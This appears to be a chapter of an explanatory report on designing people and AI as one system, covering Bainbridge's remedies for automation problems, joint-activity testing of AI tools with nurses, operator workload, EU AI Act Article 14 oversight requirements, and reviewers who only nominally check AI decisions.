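Pointing to new design and repair jobs without counting them can't test the claim that better automation raises the demand for people. Somebody always designs and repairs a machine, so if one new job anywhere were enough, no automation could ever count as substitution. Design work also grows much more slowly than the service. If 2,000 engineers develop the software for a robotaxi fleet, there are two engineers for every three cars when the fleet has 3,000 cars, but only one for every 150 when it has 300,000.

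A fair test would fix in advance which jobs count, then compare the total hours, skill and pay needed for the same number of rides. It would report development work separately and include work done by contractors, overseas staff and the fire service. Researchers could then calculate how much ridership would have to grow to make up for the lost hours.

Waymo tracks how often its cars ask for help and says the rate per mile has fallen. But Waymo and the six other companies that Senator Markey's office questioned in 2026 all refused to say how often their remote staff step in.

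## Designing people and AI as one system

If a job still needs a person, designers have to make sure that the person can do it well. Most of the remedies Bainbridge proposed for the problems she described also apply to AI. Later researchers developed methods for planning and testing people and machines together. Many accidents show what can happen without such precautions, but few experiments measure how much these precautions help.

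### Bainbridge's remedies

Bainbridge wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously". A controller that compensates for a weak pump should report this while someone still has time to act. Such a warning might have helped the crew of a Boeing 747 whose autopilot hid the effects of a failed engine until the plane went into a dive. But too many flashing red lights confuse people. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) add in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a “Team Player” in Joint Human-Agent Activity* that alarms with fixed thresholds usually go off too early, when nothing needs doing, or too late to help.

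Bainbridge argued that if a person has to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them at a speed and by methods the person can follow, even if other methods are more efficient. Someone who disagrees with a decision can then trace it back to the step that went wrong. This slows the computer down, and the checking may still not be worthwhile. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators made the decisions themselves anyway and had to check the computer as well. This approach is also harder to apply to AI that learns from examples, because the reasons it writes out may not be the ones that produced its answer.

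To keep their skills, operators could control the process by hand for a short part of each shift. Some might welcome this. Bainbridge knew of a plant where operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were present. The evidence that regular practice would preserve operators' skills is indirect. Airline pilots with more practice fly better by hand, but this doesn't show how much practice is enough. Also, if a clinic turned off its polyp-detecting AI one day a week so that doctors could practice, patients seen that day would lose any benefit from it.

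Bainbridge recommended simulators where hands-on control is impractical. A crude simulator can teach operators how a plant behaves, but they need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, training for extreme situations should teach general problem-solving strategies rather than specific responses. The evidence for this approach is weak. In Casner's test, pilots who had practised puzzling instrument faults did no better than the others, though perhaps their practice had been too predictable.

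When people can't react in time, the machine has to respond on its own. Bainbridge said engineers should not build a plant if they can't make that response reliable and a failure would cause unacceptable damage. With a little more time, operators can stabilise the process using actions they have practised intensively, while the computer does whatever they can't do fast enough. With several minutes, they may be able to work out what is wrong. By the same reasoning, a bank whose AI agent can make thousands of payments a minute should limit the payments in software, because an employee watching couldn't stop the agent soon enough.

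### What people and machines need to know about each other

In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) name observability and directability as two basic requirements for a machine that works with people. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) add predictability and build a design method around all three.

Observability means each party can see what it needs to know about the other's state and how the other views the task. Predictability means each can rely on what the other will do next. Directability means each can influence the other's actions with an order, suggestion or warning. A car's navigation program is observable if it shows the route, predictable if it announces turns in advance, and directable if the driver can choose another road.

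People need the same things from one another. Klein and colleagues watched an army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a shared display. The display didn't show who had noticed it, so the brigade commander called a staff member to make sure they had seen it.

Hospitals have a similar problem when a patient gets worse and the nurse and doctor don't both know it. Armitage (2024), in *How AI improves physician and nurse collaboration*, describes an AI model at Stanford Hospital that predicts such declines and alerts them both. OR Manager, a trade publication, reports that "deterioration events" fell by 10.4 per cent. That is the effect of the whole system, including the prediction and the care that followed, so it doesn't show how much the shared alert contributed.

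Information can also flow from people to the machine. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, a system called CONCERN calculates hourly risk scores partly from how often nurses check on each patient. The rest of the team can then see a nurse's unspoken worry.

Johnson and colleagues warn that too much information can be as harmful as too little, so designers should provide only what the joint work requires. Klein and colleagues point out that a system that adapts to its operator may become harder to predict, which may make the operator less willing to adapt to it.

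### An interdependence table for one task

Johnson and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a person and a machine to work together on a step. The one doing the step may be unable to do it alone, or may be able to do it faster or more reliably with help. For each step, the designer asks who can do it, how reliably, and whether the other could assist. The answers determine what the person and the machine must each be able to see, predict and control.

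They used this method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 competition run by DARPA, the American military research agency. One task was to make a simulated humanoid robot pick up a hose, attach it to a tap and turn a valve. The operator saw only what the screen showed, and the connection had a delay of at least half a second. The table below is based on their account of picking up the hose.

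| Step | Who can do it | Who can assist | What they need from each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the hose | Operator | Nobody | The operator needs the robot's video; the robot needs to be told where the hose is |
| Walk to the hose | Robot | Operator, by marking the hose's position | The operator needs to see where the robot places the hose, and to correct it |
| Position the hand | Either, but neither is fully reliable | Each can help the other | The operator needs a preview of where the arm can reach; the robot has to accept corrections |
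| Check the grip | Operator | Nobody | The operator needs a view that the hand doesn't block, and a way to pause the robot |

This analysis saved the team from writing software to recognise the hose, because the operator could recognise it more reliably. Instead, the operator dragged a virtual hose into position on a 3D model, and the robot used that position to plan its steps. A virtual arm turned green for positions the real arm could reach and red for those it couldn't.

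The last row of the table explains a failure during development. The team had recorded a successful grasp as a script for the robot to replay by itself. The script often failed because the robot couldn't check its own grip and the operator had no chance to check it either. The team then changed the software so the operator could preview each action and alter, repeat or skip it. In five competition runs, the operator used 50 scripts, half of them without intervening. Eight failed, and the operator recovered from all eight.

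The team came first of 26, with 52 points out of 60, and the runner-up scored 39. One competition isn't enough to show how much of that result came from the method and how much from the skill of the team, which included inventors of the method. Software has also become much better at recognising objects, so a designer would fill in the table differently today. Designers need to revise such a table whenever the machine's abilities change, or people will keep doing steps that no longer need them.

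### Ways of arranging a decision

Many AI tools advise on a single decision. Their designers can choose who answers first, who sees which cases and what the tool shows. The results below come from studies described earlier. Those studies used different tasks and measures, so their results can't show how the arrangements rank.

| Arrangement | Problem it addresses | Result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
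| AI answers first | The person overlooks possibilities | Doctors in Everett's trial scored 85%, compared with 75% without AI | The person's judgment is less independent |
| Person answers first | Copying the AI, and losing practice | Doctors in the same trial scored 82% | The person has to work through every case |
| Each case goes to one party | Double counting of shared evidence | In calculations for chest X-rays, fewer costly errors with about half the radiologists' time | Nobody catches the AI's confident errors |
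| AI shows how sure it is | Trusting all its answers equally | Endoscopists who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer in 89% of cases when it seemed very confident and 28% when it seemed very unsure | Misleading when the AI is confident and wrong |
| Prompts that force thought | Accepting an answer without working on it | Students given hints had no detectable loss on a later exam; those given solutions scored 17% lower | Extra effort; this result concerns learning, not decisions |

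The three-point difference in Everett's trial is too small to settle which order is more accurate. Having the person answer first also gives the organisation a record of the person's own answer as well as the AI's, which it needs to check whether people are correcting the AI. If the AI always answers first, nobody knows what the person would have said alone.

Sending each case to either a person or an AI works only if the person is better than the AI at the cases the person gets. Suppose an AI is confident about 800 of 1,000 cases and gets 792 of them right, but only 158 of the other 200. Alone, it gets 950 right. If a person who doesn't see its answers gets 170 of those 200 right, the total rises to 962, and the person reads only a fifth of the cases. But the eight confident errors remain, and they are hard to find. A person who audited 40 of the 800 confident cases at random would find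 0.4 errors on average.

Combining human and AI predictions by counting votes may not improve accuracy. *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* tested this approach for predicting which emergency patients would need a hospital bed. The AI alone was right 86.7 per cent of the time, and adding the nurses' votes lowered this to 86.2 per cent. The combined rule predicted admission only if more than half the votes supported it. If the AI and the nurse had one vote each, both had to predict admission, so a nurse who spotted a sick patient the AI had missed couldn't change the result.

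Explanations can make bad advice more persuasive, as the AI's citations seemed to do for dermatologists in the trial by Chanda and colleagues. A tool could instead show evidence both for and against its answer, but that design would need its own test.

### Testing people and AI together

An accurate tool can still make its users' decisions worse. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University developed Joint Activity Testing to find out when this happens. People use the tool on cases where it performs well, moderately well or badly, and the testers look at each kind separately.

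*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports a 2025 study of 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient. They saw the patient's data alone, with an AI's estimate of the chance of an emergency, with AI notes highlighting relevant data, or with both. Good performance meant more concern about patients heading for an emergency and less about the others.

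When the AI's predictions were most accurate, participants did 53 to 67 per cent better than without AI. When they were most misleading, participants did 96 to 120 per cent worse. Performance could fall by more than 100 per cent because the study measured how well people distinguished emergency patients from other patients. For example, if people without AI gave emergency patients an average concern rating of 7 and other patients 3, the gap would be 4 points. A 60 per cent improvement would widen the gap to 6.4, a 100 per cent fall would close it, and a 120 per cent fall would leave people slightly more worried about the patients who were safe.

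Misleading predictions caused mistakes even in cases that participants handled easily without AI. Adding notes made little difference. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that performance collapsed even when the accompanying data didn't support the wrong prediction. Rayo thought the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, had overwhelmed everything else.

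Although the losses were larger than the gains, such a tool could still help on average. At the midpoints of those two ranges, people would do worse overall with the tool than without it only if it misled them in more than about 36 per cent of cases. If it misled them in only 5 per cent, the average improvement would be about 52 per cent. But that average would not show how many patients' emergencies the nurses missed because of the tool, and a hospital needs both figures to decide whether the gains are worth the harm.

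Most participants were students, and none could examine a patient, so experienced nurses on a ward might resist bad predictions better. The study included too few licensed nurses to settle this. A less prominent display might also have done less harm.

Testers have to look for misleading cases deliberately, because if an AI is wrong 1 per cent of the time, 200 random cases will contain only about two errors. But people who see many errors during a test may trust the AI less than they would at work, so the test could underestimate automation bias. Bainbridge gave a similar warning about making a computer fail more often to keep its operators alert. Hiding a few misleading cases among many ordinary ones would be more realistic, but slower.

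A hospital also can't rely entirely on tests done elsewhere. *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework*, a review of AI in nursing, found that performance during development did not reliably predict performance in use. It also cites evidence that whether a tool benefited patients depended mainly on its usability and fit with nurses' work, rather than its accuracy.

### Cases per operator and the authority to stop

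The number of systems one person can supervise depends on how long the person takes to understand each problem and fix it. Suppose a delivery robot asks for help once every two hours, and a remote operator needs two minutes to solve the problem. An operator who is busy half the time can look after 30 robots. If the operator also needs three minutes to work out what is happening, the limit falls to 12. Better displays could raise the limit again by shortening those three minutes.

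Operators also need spare time for surges. If a power cut leaves ten of those robots needing help at once, the last one waits 45 minutes. A computer can take over some tasks when the operator is busy. Bainbridge cites an experiment by Chu and Rouse in which the computer did this once a certain number of tasks were waiting. But the operator has to know which tasks the computer has taken, or some may not get done.

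Someone responsible for safety also needs the authority to stop the system, and the system needs a safe way to stop. Employers have to accept some unnecessary stops. If a stop costs $1,000 and an accident costs $1 million, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of an accident is above 0.1 per cent. Even if only one stop in 100 prevented an accident, the stops would still be worthwhile. If employers judge operators mainly by how long the system keeps running, operators will probably stop it too rarely.

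### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act turns some of these ideas into legal requirements for high-risk AI, which includes many systems used in hiring and medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 14* page says that companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), those people should be able to understand the system's abilities and limits and interpret its output correctly. Under the wording reproduced by activeMind.legal, a law firm, they must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" the output and stop the system in a safe state. They must also remain aware of automation bias.

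These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which cites delays in preparing technical standards, sets the starting date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Vara, the company whose AI can clear mammograms without a radiologist, therefore built its oversight arrangements well before the rules required them.

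Article 14 directly addresses people's ability to understand, override and stop a system. Its requirement that people remain aware of automation bias is weaker, because training and instructions do not prevent that bias. Morey, Rayo and Woods also criticise the article for not examining how AI changes people's decisions. A company might try to comply by adding a warning label and a stop button without finding out whether users notice the system's errors.

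Regulators could instead measure whether oversight works by asking for results from tests of users and the AI together, such as the share of misleading recommendations that trained users reject. This would cost more than reviewing documents, and regulators would have to decide what share is good enough.

### When the human check is only nominal

Human oversight can also make a system look safer than it is. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, one commentator complains that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea". Suppose a company gives a reviewer 400 AI decisions to approve in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each. If a proper check takes five minutes, the reviewer can properly check only 96. The company can still say that a person approved all 400, and blame the reviewer when one is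 wrong. Its managers might also accept a less reliable AI because they believe someone is catching its errors.

Scientific American describes how nurses had to deal with the shortcomings of an algorithm for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Later evaluations found the algorithm substantially less accurate than its maker, Epic, had advertised. Epic says that studies in clinical settings found better outcomes with the algorithm and that the second version performs better.

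Nobody knows how often organisations use human checks to shift blame. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of AI that acts with some independence, found no study that evaluated who was held accountable after an AI error. Only two of the 13 reports it included tested nurses and AI in live work. The objection therefore rests mostly on reasoning and individual cases, but it is still a good reason to ask an organisation for evidence that its reviewers catch errors.

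When a reviewer almost never changes an AI's decisions, the AI may almost always be right, or the reviewer may be missing its errors. An organisation can find out which by planting known errors among the cases, with a way to stop them from reaching a patient or customer. The check is working if reviewers catch most of the planted errors. If they miss most, the organisation can give them more time or better information and test them again. If that doesn't help, it should stop counting the check as a safeguard.

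Involving a person can serve purposes other than accuracy. Someone refused a loan may want to explain their circumstances to a human who can change the decision. A reviewer with 72 seconds and no authority to approve the loan can't give them that chance either.
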